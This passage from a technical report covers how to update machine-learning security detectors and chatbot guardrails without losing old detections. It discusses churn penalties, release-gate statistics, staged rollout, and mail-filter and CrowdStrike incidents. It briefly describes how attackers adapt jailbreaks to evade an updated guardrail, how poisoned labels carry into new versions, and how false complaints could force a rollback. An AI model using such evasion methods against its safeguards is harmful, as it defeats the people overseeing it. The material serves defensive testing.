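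Penalising a new image classifier for departing from the old one's answers reduced the NFR more when the penalty also covered images the old one got wrong. Yan and colleagues found that the NFR fell from 6.44% to 5.25% when they applied the penalty only where the old classifier was right, and to 3.90% when they applied it equally to all images. They explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples. Keeping the equal penalty and adding five times as much again where the old classifier was right reduced the NFR to 2.35%, but too much extra weight raised it to 6.94%.

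The idea comes from earlier work. Cormier and colleagues blended each correct training label with the old model's prediction when that prediction was right, and used a weaker version of the label when the prediction was wrong. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a new model to imitate the old one is equivalent to training it under an explicit limit on churn.

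Ghiani and colleagues added positive-congruent training to each of their update methods. It reduced the loss of old detections, but sometimes at a high price:

| Detector and test apps | Malware lost per update, without the penalty | With it | Detection rate, without the penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI, past and current ELSA apps | 3.40% | 1.19% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| SI, past and current TESSERACT apps | 2.92% | 1.75% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
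| SI, current and future TESSERACT apps | 2.14% | 0.79% | 70.6% | 62.0% |
| Deeper network trained on new apps only, past and current ELSA apps | 7.08% | 3.35% | 76.3% | 63.9% |

In the first row, the penalty lowers detection by less than a point and prevents about two thirds of the negative flips. In the last two rows, it leaves far more malware undetected than it prevents from flipping in each update. Negative flips fall partly because there are fewer detections to lose, but that isn't the only reason, since in the third row the share of detected malware lost also fell, from about 3.0% to 1.3%.

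The penalty also reduced false alarms, so a lower cut-off may recover some of the lost detection. Ghiani and colleagues don't compare the detectors at equal false positive rates. They suggest using the penalty where the return of an old threat would do serious harm, and prioritizing future performance where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

### When the old version was wrong or poisoned

This kind of training counts the old version as right when it agreed with the stored label. If a poisoned sample is falsely labeled benign and the old version learned that label, the mistake counts as right, and the penalty preserves it with the full weight of α + β.

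Correcting the label removes only β from the weight. With the settings Ghiani and colleagues used, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the weight falls from 1.5 to 1, so two thirds of the pull towards the poisoned verdict remains. The corrected label pulls the other way, but the new version can still inherit part of the mistake. Ghiani and colleagues assume that all labels are correct, so their tests don't measure how much of it is inherited. After poisoning, it is safer to compare against a version from before the attack, or to turn off the penalty on affected items.

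Wrong labels also distort the NFR. If the old version matched a wrong label and the new version gives the correct answer, the calculation counts the improvement as a negative flip. The same happens when an operator changes its policy but doesn't relabel the test data.

Krisiloff's experiment suggests that using the old version's classifications in retraining can help when labels contain accidental errors. One retrained version of the FireEye detector gave less weight to training files that the old version had misclassified. It introduced fewer new errors than ordinary retraining, 0.09% compared with 0.12%, and was slightly more accurate, at 99.38%. Krisiloff suggests that some of the misclassified files had wrong labels. But the old version also misclassifies real new threats, and a detector that gives them less weight may learn them more slowly.

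### Keeping old data or the old detector

Training on all past data gave the best overall results in Ghiani and colleagues' tests because it reduced lost detections without lowering the detection rate. On TESSERACT, it caught 92.3% of malware and lost 0.54% per update, compared with 84.9% and 2.92% for training on new apps alone. Sangfor can keep all its data because each threat adds only a few thousand examples, but an antivirus company may have too much to retrain on.

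Replay trains each update on new data and a store of old examples, which takes less computation than retraining on all past data. Increasing the store to 1,000 apps cut lost detections by nearly half, with little effect on overall performance. Replay is weaker when each update introduces new classes. Ghiani and colleagues taught a classifier to recognise 100 malware families, ten at a time. With 1,000 stored apps, its average accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 90.8% when it trained on all past data. A small store has room for only a few examples of each family, and any tampering with the store carries over to later versions.

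Methods that constrain the new model need no stored apps. In these tests, matching the old version's outputs worked better than limiting changes to its parameters, though the low weights for EWC and SI make that comparison uncertain. Krisiloff used a simpler constraint, keeping the old detector's 1,000 decision trees and adding 100 new ones. This introduced 113 new errors, while ordinary retraining introduced 246 and had almost the same accuracy. This method works only if the old and new versions use the same features.

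An operator can also keep the old detector running and flag an item if either version flags it. This preserves every old detection, along with every old false alarm. If each version flags 0.1% of benign items, the pair flags between 0.1% and 0.2%. Keeping every past version would cause more false alarms with each update. Old signatures are often narrower, so keeping them alongside the new model usually adds fewer false alarms, but they protect against fewer variants.

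In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg combine the outputs of the previous and current versions instead of accepting every alarm from either. In their tests on images, text and tables, this reduced churn more than existing methods did and took less computation than running a large group of models. Yan and colleagues used such a group to cut the NFR of their image classifier to 1.70%, but averaging 16 networks in each version took about 16 times as many parameters. *ELODI* (2022) rules out the approach for large-scale use because running every network takes too much computation.

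A detector can instead choose one old specialist for each item. Song and colleagues built a detector for AI agents that freezes each specialist after its task and sends each new item to the specialist whose training data was most similar in size and types of operation. Final accuracy was 13.08 percentage points higher than with replay. A frozen specialist's verdicts don't change, but adding a new specialist can still cause negative flips if it receives items that an old one handled correctly.

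### Losing resistance to altered attacks

An update can also weaken a detector against deliberate changes to an item. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers designed to resist small changes that cause mistakes. Even when they replaced a classifier with one that was more resistant on average, about 2 to 6% of test images went from resistant to vulnerable.

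Positive-congruent training made this problem worse. In one update, it reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, but the share of images that lost their resistance rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. The training used only unaltered images, which probably explains much of the damage. Adding altered images reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

Angioni and colleagues' own method also trains on altered images. It keeps the new model close to the old one where the old one resisted the alteration, and close to the stronger replacement model everywhere else. In the same update, ordinary negative flips fell to 2.27% and losses of resistance to 4.85%. Averaged over ten updates, the method reduced losses of resistance by only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply switching models. Angioni and colleagues tested it on small photographs and leave malware and spam to future work, but their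 results are a good reason to test a detector's penalty on negative flips with altered items as well as unaltered ones.

### Predicting which items will flip

If operators could predict negative flips, they could send those items to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in updates to open-weight language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while the newer model chose the howler monkey.

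The best sign varied by task. The new model's confidence was the most useful on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer more often improved the prediction. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single comparison. Sheng and Lu's NFR counts only items the old model got right, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Ghiani and colleagues.

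An operator can also train a second copy of the new model on a resampled version of the same data and see where the two copies disagree. On all eight chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), their disagreement predicted which outputs would flip on retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did.

Neither study tested security detectors, where falling back to the old version carries an extra risk. Operators often update a detector because the old version misses a new attack. If the new version is unsure about some examples of that attack, an automatic fallback would send them to the old version, which would let them through.

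## What tests should an update pass before release?

A release gate checks each new version of a detector against fixed limits and earlier versions, and keeps the old version in place if the new one fails. Software teams have long run automatic tests on every change to a program, but a participant in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) called best practices for machine learning "less defined". The paper recommends logging a model's scores at every change, but for a detector, logging only the average isn't enough.

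### Six test sets

No single test set reveals every kind of damage, so a gate needs several:

| Test set | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Past threats, with a separate set for each | Attacks that the detector used to catch and now misses |
| Recent traffic, newer than all the training data | Poor performance on current items |
| Ordinary benign traffic | The number of false alarms users will get |
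| Benign items close to the boundary | A detector that blocks a whole subject or style |
| Small user groups and topics | Damage too narrow to move an overall score |
| Attacks adapted to the new version | Weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses |

Both benign sets are needed. Ordinary traffic contains few hard cases, so a version that blocks every mention of gambling might barely change the false positive rate there. The near-boundary set would clearly reveal the problem, but the false positive rate on that set is higher than the one most users will experience.

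A test set for a past threat should include attacks that the old version caught. Ming and colleagues drew Sangfor's test sets from harmful requests that the guardrail had let through and benign ones it had wrongly flagged, and staff wrote more benign examples where there were too few. Such a set is good for checking whether an update fixes the problem, but it can't show what the update breaks, because an item that the old version got wrong can't become a negative flip.

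Small groups need their own test sets because a random sample contains too few of their items. Alboushy and colleagues tested their web-attack detector on 9,232 events, only 60 of which were attacks on broken login systems. Its score for separating attacks from normal traffic had a 95% interval of 0.962 to 0.973. Its score for naming the type of attack had a wider interval, 0.889 to 0.921, which they attributed to the small classes. They advise operators to monitor each class as well as the average.

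Attackers adapt to whichever version is live, so a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time. Ming and colleagues generated 500 attacks with a published method that searches for effective rewrites in classical Chinese, and tested every version on them. Developers could instead rerun the search on each new version, with the same number of tries, and compare how often it succeeds. When Liang and colleagues let an attacker rewrite attacks that CAITLYN's new rules had blocked, 60% of those the attacker could freely change got through, whereas retesting the original attacks would have shown none getting through.

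All these test sets have to stay separate from the data the loop collects and generates. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a language model can turn one observed jailbreak into hundreds of training examples. If the original is in the test set, the detector has in effect trained on part of the test. Each observed attack and everything derived from it should therefore go entirely to training or entirely to testing. Before drawing the test set, Sangfor sets aside the examples that start a round. Test items also shouldn't all come from the language model that writes the training data, since a detector can learn that model's style.

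### How many benign items a test needs

A new version that flags none of 3,000 benign items may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n items is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, so after 3,000 items the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 items without a false alarm.

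Sangfor's test set for physical-harm misinformation has 128 harmful items and 56 benign ones. Just after its training round on that threat, the guardrail scored 99.21, which works out to two misses and no false alarms. But finding no false alarms in 56 benign items is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5.2%.

Comparing two versions takes more data than setting a limit for one. If the old rate is p and the operator wants to detect a rise to q, each version needs about

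n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

items. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Old false positive rate | Rise to detect | Items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% | to 0.15% | about 78,400 |
| 0.01% | to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

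The formula assumes that each version is tested on a separate sample. Running both versions on the same items can reduce the number needed. If the new version repeats all the old false alarms and adds as many again, about 7,900 items are enough to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the two versions have no false alarms in common, the test again needs about 23,500 items.

These tests need little human work when harmful items are rare. Only flagged items can be false alarms, so people don't have to read the rest. In a sample of 23,500, they would read any harmful items the detector flags, plus about 24 benign ones at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or 47 at 0.2%.

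### Gains don't cancel losses

When two versions have classified the same items, an analyst would normally compare them with McNemar's test. It ignores items that both versions got right or both got wrong. If L is the number of losses and G the number of gains, the statistic is

(G − L)² / (G + L)

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5% level. The losses and gains are the negative and positive flips that Ghiani and colleagues count.

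Suppose an update misses 40 known threats that the old version caught and catches 60 that the old version missed. The statistic for McNemar's test is 20² / 100 = 4, which counts as a significant improvement, although a common correction lowers it to 3.61, just short of significance. An update that newly misses 400 threats and newly catches 460 also passes, with a statistic of 4.19. The test only assesses whether the new version is right more often, not whether the losses are acceptable.

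A non-significant result does not mean that an update is safe. Suppose a new version misses five of 128 known attacks that the old version caught, and catches none that the old version missed. An exact form of the test gives a p-value of 6.25%, which isn't significant at the 5% level, even though the detector has lost about 4% of the attacks in the set.

A new version passes a non-inferiority test only if the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, apply the test to each measure separately. An update is acceptable if no measure worsens by more than its margin and at least one improves. For a detector, the measures would include the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a gain in one couldn't hide a large loss in the other. The test still counts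 only net losses, so a release gate also has to limit how many threats the old version caught and the new one misses.

### The cost of reusing a test set

A gate that rarely passes a bad update can still pass one eventually. If it has a 5% chance of passing each version it should block, the chance that it passes at least one of 50 such versions is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A loop that retrains weekly could produce that many versions in a year. Most real updates are improvements, so the actual risk is lower, but it grows with every bad version the loop proposes. Lowering the chance of error to 0.1% per test would keep the total risk across 50 bad versions below 5%, but it would require larger test sets or block more good updates.

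Reusing the same test set makes the test less reliable, because earlier results influence later updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes and tested them all on the same 100 items. The developer made small changes to the model and continued in any direction that passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change should have failed.

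A gate that allowed each test a 10% chance of error let through at least one inferior version in 75% of the runs. By the end, its results suggested that the model's ability to rank positive items above negative ones had improved by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Sangfor's automated loop retrains versions that fail its gate and then tests them again. If it uses the same test items each time, the version that finally passes has been selected partly for doing well on those items, even if no one intended that. The same happens if an operator retrains with different random starting values until one run passes. If ten attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly pass.

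Feng and colleagues' remedy reveals only whether each update passed, and it divides a fixed error allowance among all possible sequences of results. When an update passes, later tests can reuse its share of the allowance. The method kept the chance of approving any inferior version at the intended 10%, and wasted less of the allowance than equal division did. In a second simulation, with 800 test items and 15 chances to submit a mostly beneficial update, the best of the new procedures approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under equal division.

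### Three ways to protect a test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a reusable holdout, in which software called Thresholdout controls developers' access to the test data. When developers ask for a version's accuracy, the software compares the version's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test data. If the difference is within a slightly random threshold, the software returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it returns the test accuracy with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering once the budget is gone.

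With a threshold of one point, if a version scores 98.5% on the training data and 98.1% on the test data, the method would normally report 98.5%. If a version scores 99.4% on the training data and 96.9% on the test data, the method would report a figure near 96.9%, and the budget would shrink.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true value. It can answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them involve overfitting, but it needs a very large test set. By the constants in the proof, answering 50 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five, would require about 25 million test items. Those constants are cautious, so the method may work with fewer items, but without the guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that returns only yes or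 no and can handle more kinds of questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for scoring machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to climb a public ranking. The organiser releases a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set step. Otherwise, the entrant gets the old best score back. If the best error rate so far is 5% and the step is one point, a version with 4.6% gets back "5%", and one with 3.7% gets back "4%".

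The Ladder stops developers from tuning to small random differences in score. It guarantees that the best score reported so far is close to the true best, with an error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every version. A release gate also has to measure how much worse a version is on an old threat, which the Ladder would hide.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that calculates how much test data a release check needs. The operator writes a condition, such as "the new version is at least two points more accurate than the old one", and sets the tolerance, the reliability and the number of updates to test. After testing that many updates, the tool prompts for a new test set, and developers can use the old one for their own experiments.

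Checking whether 32 updates meet a minimum accuracy, to within five percentage points and with 99.99% reliability, takes 6,279 labelled items if developers see each pass or fail at once. Checking to within one point takes 156,956. If only someone outside the development team sees the results, the one-point check takes 63,381. In the tool's strict mode, an unclear result counts as a fail, so a pass means the condition holds with the stated reliability.

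Renggli and colleagues reduce the labeling work by having people label only the items where the old and new versions disagree, since the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If at most 10% of verdicts differ, about 2,188 labels per update are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point. At five seconds a label, that takes about three hours. For a detector, the same labels also identify the negative flips in the sample, which are items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

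The tool doesn't support F1 scores, and overall accuracy can't replace them when harmful items are rare. If 100 items in a million are harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. An operator can instead test harmful and benign items separately. Accuracy on the harmful items equals the detection rate, and accuracy on the benign items equals one minus the false positive rate. But a tolerance of one percentage point is much too coarse for a false positive rate near 0.1%.

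All three guarantees assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the traffic of interest, and drift breaks this assumption. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same point about methods that control errors over a series of updates. For recent traffic, it is therefore better to collect a new test set each round, which also avoids the problem of reusing test data. Protection against reuse matters most for past threats, where fresh examples may no longer exist.

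### What Sangfor's release rule allows

Sangfor's gate requires an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows the score on each earlier threat to fall by up to 5 points per round. Checking every earlier threat is a strength, but the limits are loose, and F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number.

The gambling test set has 357 harmful and 399 benign items. A version could score above 95 by catching every harmful item but flagging 37 benign ones, a false positive rate of 9.3%, or by raising no false alarms but missing 33 harmful items. If a later update left detection unchanged, the 5-point limit would let the released guardrail's false positive rate rise from 1.5% to about 11% in a single round.

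These rates don't describe live traffic, because the benign half of the set consists of past false alarms and near-boundary cases. The release rule includes no test on ordinary requests. Ming and colleagues also tracked six public benchmarks that the rule doesn't use. On a content-moderation set from OpenAI, the score fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round and then recovered to 76.95.

Because each comparison starts from the latest version, a threat could also lose 4.9 points in each of five rounds and fall from 98 to 73.5 without ever breaking the limit. Nothing that severe happened in Sangfor's six rounds, but one set did decline twice in a row. These are the results on the 500 reproduced classical-Chinese attacks, a set without benign items:

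| Version released after the round on | F1 score | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-harm misinformation | 97.33 | 474 | 26 |
| Gambling | 94.63 | 449 | 51 |
| Role-play | 93.05 | 435 | 65 |
| Mathematical symbols | 94.03 | about 444 | about 56 |

Over two releases, misses rose from 26 to 65, while the F1 score fell only 4.28 points. From a starting F1 of 97.33, the 5-point limit would have allowed a net loss of 45 detections in one update. The number of detections lost may be higher than these net figures, because newly caught attacks offset some of the losses.

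Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same process for medical software, with margins of 5 points. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped with each update. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

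A policy that compared each proposed update only with the last approved version let both measures decline steadily. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

Comparing only with the first version is a poor alternative. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A gate that compared them only with the first version did about as badly as approving everything, because it could approve updates that lost all the later improvements. Comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance, since the tests were less strict and good updates passed more readily. Protecting against slow decline may therefore delay fixes for urgent threats.

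### A worked gate

The operator of a chatbot guardrail that screens a million requests a day might keep three earlier releases as fixed references: the first, the latest at the start of the year and the one with the best record on past threats. The operator then runs each new version and the references on the same items. The limits below are examples, and the right ones depend on the harm that a miss or a false alarm would do.

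| Test | Limit | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threat, 500 attacks | At least 475 caught | 488 | Pass |
| Past threat A, 500 attacks | At most 10 fewer caught than the best reference (474) | 470 | Pass |
| Past threat B, 500 attacks | At most 10 fewer caught than the best reference (468) | 455 | **Fail** |
| Ordinary benign traffic, 30,000 recent requests | At most 20 flagged | 14 | Pass |
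| Near-boundary benign requests, 1,000 | At most 20 flagged | 17 | Pass |
| 40 topics and user groups, 3,000 benign requests each | At most 9 flagged in any group | 6 in the worst group | Pass |
| 200 blocked attacks, with five rewrites each | At most 60 get through | 45 | Pass |
| 200 protected detections | None lost | None | Pass |

The new version fails because it catches 13 fewer examples of threat B than the best reference. F1 on those 500 attacks falls from 96.7 to 95.3, a drop that Sangfor's rule would allow.

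The limit of 20 false alarms comes from the same kind of calculation as the rule for 3,000 items. If a version raises 20 false alarms in 30,000 requests, the operator can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A version with a true rate of 0.05% would pass about 92% of the time, and a version with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 4% of the time.

The limit for each of the 40 groups has to allow for the number of tests. At a true rate of 0.1%, each group should produce about three false alarms. Ten or more would occur by chance in about one group in 900, so if ten counts as a failure, an acceptable version has roughly a 4% chance of failing in at least one of the 40. Setting the limit at the usual 5% level for each group would produce about two false warnings per update. Even with the limit at ten, the test would easily catch a version that blocks every question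 about one medicine, if that medicine has its own group.

The test with rewritten attacks is the least precise. If 20% of them succeeded against the old version, a sample of 200 could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 32%. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100 attacks per version.

The protected list holds attacks that have caused serious harm or that criminals still use. It has to be short, because retraining changes some verdicts by chance. If each protected item had a 0.1% chance of flipping, a list of 200 would block 18% of updates, and at 1% it would block 87%. The operator can reduce this problem by adding a narrow rule for each protected attack and testing the guardrail and its rules together. The operator should also test the model on slightly altered copies of each attack, since a rule may catch only the original.

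To limit what the retraining loop can learn from the release tests, the training software receives only a pass or a fail for each row. Staff may need to read the examples of threat B that the update newly misses to find the cause. Once they use an example to fix the guardrail, they move it to the training data and replace it in the tests with an unseen attack of the same kind.

An urgent threat can justify releasing a version that fails its release tests. Under the operator's rule for exceptions, someone who didn't build the version must approve the release and record which limit it failed, why the failure was accepted, any stopgap for the lost detections, and a deadline for replacing it with a corrected version. Later updates are never compared with a version released this way, so its losses don't lower the standard for them. If a policy change makes a protected item acceptable, staff relabel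 it before testing the new version, so that nobody can remove an item just because the version failed on it.

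## How should an update be released, watched and reversed?

A release gate tests a new version on stored items, but live traffic always contains things the stored items don't. Many operators therefore release updates in stages. They first run the new version without showing anyone its verdicts, then give it a small share of the traffic, then widen that share while keeping the old version ready. The stages catch different faults. Two security companies have published detailed accounts of what happened when their fastest updates skipped these stages.

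### Running the new version unseen

In parallel running, often called shadow mode, the old version still controls what gets blocked while the new one classifies the same traffic and only records its results.

Comparing the two versions takes little labelling, because staff can concentrate on the requests they classify differently. Suppose a guardrail screens a million requests a day. The new version would block 1,100 that the old one passed, and pass 400 that the old one blocked. Staff read a random 100 from each group and find three harmful requests in the first and two in the second. At those rates, the new version would catch about 33 more attacks a day but miss about 8 that the old one caught. It would also add about 1,070 false alarms and remove about 390. An operator might well reject the update on these figures, even if it had passed every test before release.

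Parallel running also helps with the problem that blocked items rarely get a true label. Requests that only the new version would block still reach the chatbot, so staff can look at the answers. But parallel running can't reveal attacks that both versions miss. It also can't show which blocks users would complain about or how attackers would adapt, because neither group sees the new version's verdicts.

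The main drawback is the extra computing time, since two detectors scan everything. The new version also has to run separately from the old one, or a crash could stop both. This is hard for security software that runs in an operating system's kernel, where a fault in the new version can crash the whole machine even if nobody uses its verdicts.

### What a canary can detect

A canary release lets the new version act on a small share of live traffic before it handles the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

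Suppose the canary receives 10,000 benign items a day, or about 1,670 in four hours. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will wrongly flag about 1.7 of them on average. At 1%, it will flag about 17. An operator might halt the release at six false alarms:

| True false positive rate | Average false alarms in four hours | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 3.3 | 12% |
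| 1% | 17 | 99.9% |

The rule almost always catches a tenfold rise and usually misses a doubling. Even the tenfold rise is visible only if someone counts the false alarms. If users report one in 20, a canary with a 1% false-alarm rate produces an average of 0.8 reports in four hours, and 43% of such canaries would finish with no reports. Having staff read everything the canary flags solves this and takes little work, because there are fewer than 20 items.

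Lost detections are much harder to find this way. If 100 items in a million are harmful, four hours of canary traffic contain about 0.17 harmful items on average. The operator therefore has to rely on pre-release tests to find lost detections, although sending a few stored attacks through the live canary would confirm that the deployed system still catches them.

A company's own employees are a convenient canary group and will notice a crash, but their mail or questions may differ from its customers'. A random sample of traffic is better for finding wrong classifications. The operator can compare it with an equal sample that stays on the old version over the same hours, so that an ordinary busy morning isn't mistaken for a fault.

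### Exchange Online flags ordinary mail

In April 2025, a machine learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, started marking legitimate messages with Adobe links as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* dates the fault from 09:04 UTC on 22 April to 11:04 on 24 April, or 50 hours. Microsoft said the messages resembled those used in spam attacks. It didn't mention an update, so either the model or the mail may have changed. Microsoft then reprocessed the affected links, but in its explanation it didn't identify a missing check or a lasting change to how it tests the model.

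A rollback could not undo all of the damage. Microsoft's security software also flagged the Adobe links as malicious, and users of ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files, uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made those analyses private to stop the leak.

The next day, Exchange Online began quarantining mail from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft again blamed a machine learning model and announced a fix on 2 May. On 30 April, a customer, janakkhadka (2025), asked other users about the problem in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* and found that Microsoft's service-health page hadn't shown it at first. Someone replied on 1 May that Microsoft had reverted a change, so the reversal took about six days. Neither account identifies the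 check that failed, but scoring a sample of ordinary Gmail messages with both versions of the model might have exposed the fault before release.

In the third case, an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, quarantined legitimate mail starting on 5 February 2026, according to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026). The incident lasted seven and a half days, including the time taken to deliver the held messages. Microsoft promised to review how it introduces such rules, but its notice doesn't specify which test the rule had passed or skipped.

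There have been other faults like these. In December 2024, Microsoft attributed false alarms on outgoing mail to a recent change in its spam model, according to AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024). Four months earlier, a false signature match had sent some messages with images to quarantine as malware. That fault lasted only four hours, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft 365 was quarantining some image-containing emails (EX873252)* (2024).

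In all five cases the software kept running. A monitor that watched only for errors and slow replies would have found nothing wrong.

### A detection rule that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a sensor program on each customer's computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows sensors two new detection rules to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One of the rules crashed the computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the reversal at 05:27, 78 minutes after the release.

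CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that could refer to 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The new rule required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its data, which crashed Windows.

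Several checks could have prevented this but didn't. The software that validated new rules also assumed 21 inputs, and the tests used wildcards for the 21st. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked since March, but none used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that the new one was safe.

CrowdStrike also did not stage the release of its fast updates, the detection rules. These went straight to everyone because they were meant to keep up with attackers. New versions of the sensor, which include its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

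CrowdStrike has since added the missing length check and now tests every field with specific values. It releases new rules to a canary and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step to collect data. It rolls back any rule that causes crashes, slows machines or produces a spike in false positives. Customers also have more control over when and where rules arrive.

### A bad file every five minutes

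Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses. Software generates a new version of the file every few minutes and used to send each one to the whole network at once.

According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed the permissions on a database on 18 November 2025, and the query that builds a file of traits then began returning duplicate entries. The file normally lists about 60 traits, and the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the network's software, which then failed.

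A bad file affected Cloudflare's customers differently depending on which version of its software they were using. The new version crashed, and visitors got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

The loop made the fault harder to diagnose. Engineers had changed only part of the database, so the job that ran every five minutes could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence, and staff at first suspected an attack.

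An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors in customer traffic. At 13:37, staff were concentrating on restoring an earlier file. They stopped the software from producing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies staged release of configuration changes as the missing safeguard. The company already released ordinary software in stages, starting with its own employees, and could revert it automatically, but configuration changes reached the network within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual release, live monitoring and automatic rollback to these changes. If the network's software can't read a new bot-detection file, it now keeps using the old one.

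### Halting and reversing

Crashes are conspicuous, while wrong classifications can look like the detector doing its job. In these incidents, the difference shows up in how long reversal took:

| Incident | Main fault | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Crash | 78 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Crash, with some false alarms | About 3 hours |
| Exchange Online, images, August 2024 | False alarms | 4 hours |
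| Exchange Online, Adobe, April 2025 | False alarms | 50 hours |
| Exchange Online, Gmail, April 2025 | False alarms | About 6 days |
| Exchange Online, web addresses, February 2026 | False alarms | Up to 7.5 days |

Six incidents at three companies suggest that automatic halts need separate triggers for crashes and wrong classifications. Triggers based on error counts and response times can stop a crashing update within minutes, but triggers for wrong classifications have to use alarm counts, complaints and audits. The sample is small, and companies tend to publish their worst incidents.

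Withdrawing a bad update doesn't undo the damage it has already caused. CrowdStrike withdrew its rule in 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed still needed repair, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows sensors to be back online. A mail provider has to restore the old filter and release any wrongly quarantined messages, so it should keep blocked items long enough to make that possible.

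To reverse an automatic update, the operator has to stop the update loop as well as restore the old version. If Cloudflare's staff had restored the good file while the generator was still running, another bad file could have replaced it within five minutes. Similarly, a loop that retrains on stored data can produce another faulty detector if the data that caused the fault is still there. The operator should restore the old detector along with its cut-off and the settings of any software that uses its scores.

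Rolling back also reopens the gap that the update was meant to close. A narrow rule against the new attack can cover that gap temporarily. But the rule needs its own canary release, because rules caused both the CrowdStrike crash and the February 2026 quarantines.

If no version works, the operator has to choose between letting everything through and blocking everything. Cloudflare's bot detector now lets traffic through in that case, which is sensible when most visitors are harmless and websites have other defences. When a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons fails, refusing to answer until it works again would usually be safer.

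If complaints alone can trigger an automatic rollback, attackers could send enough false ones to bring back a version that misses their attacks. Spammers have tried something similar with Gmail's "not spam" reports. Complaints can safely pause a release, but someone should check a sample of them before the operator removes a protection already in use.

### Watching without prompt labels

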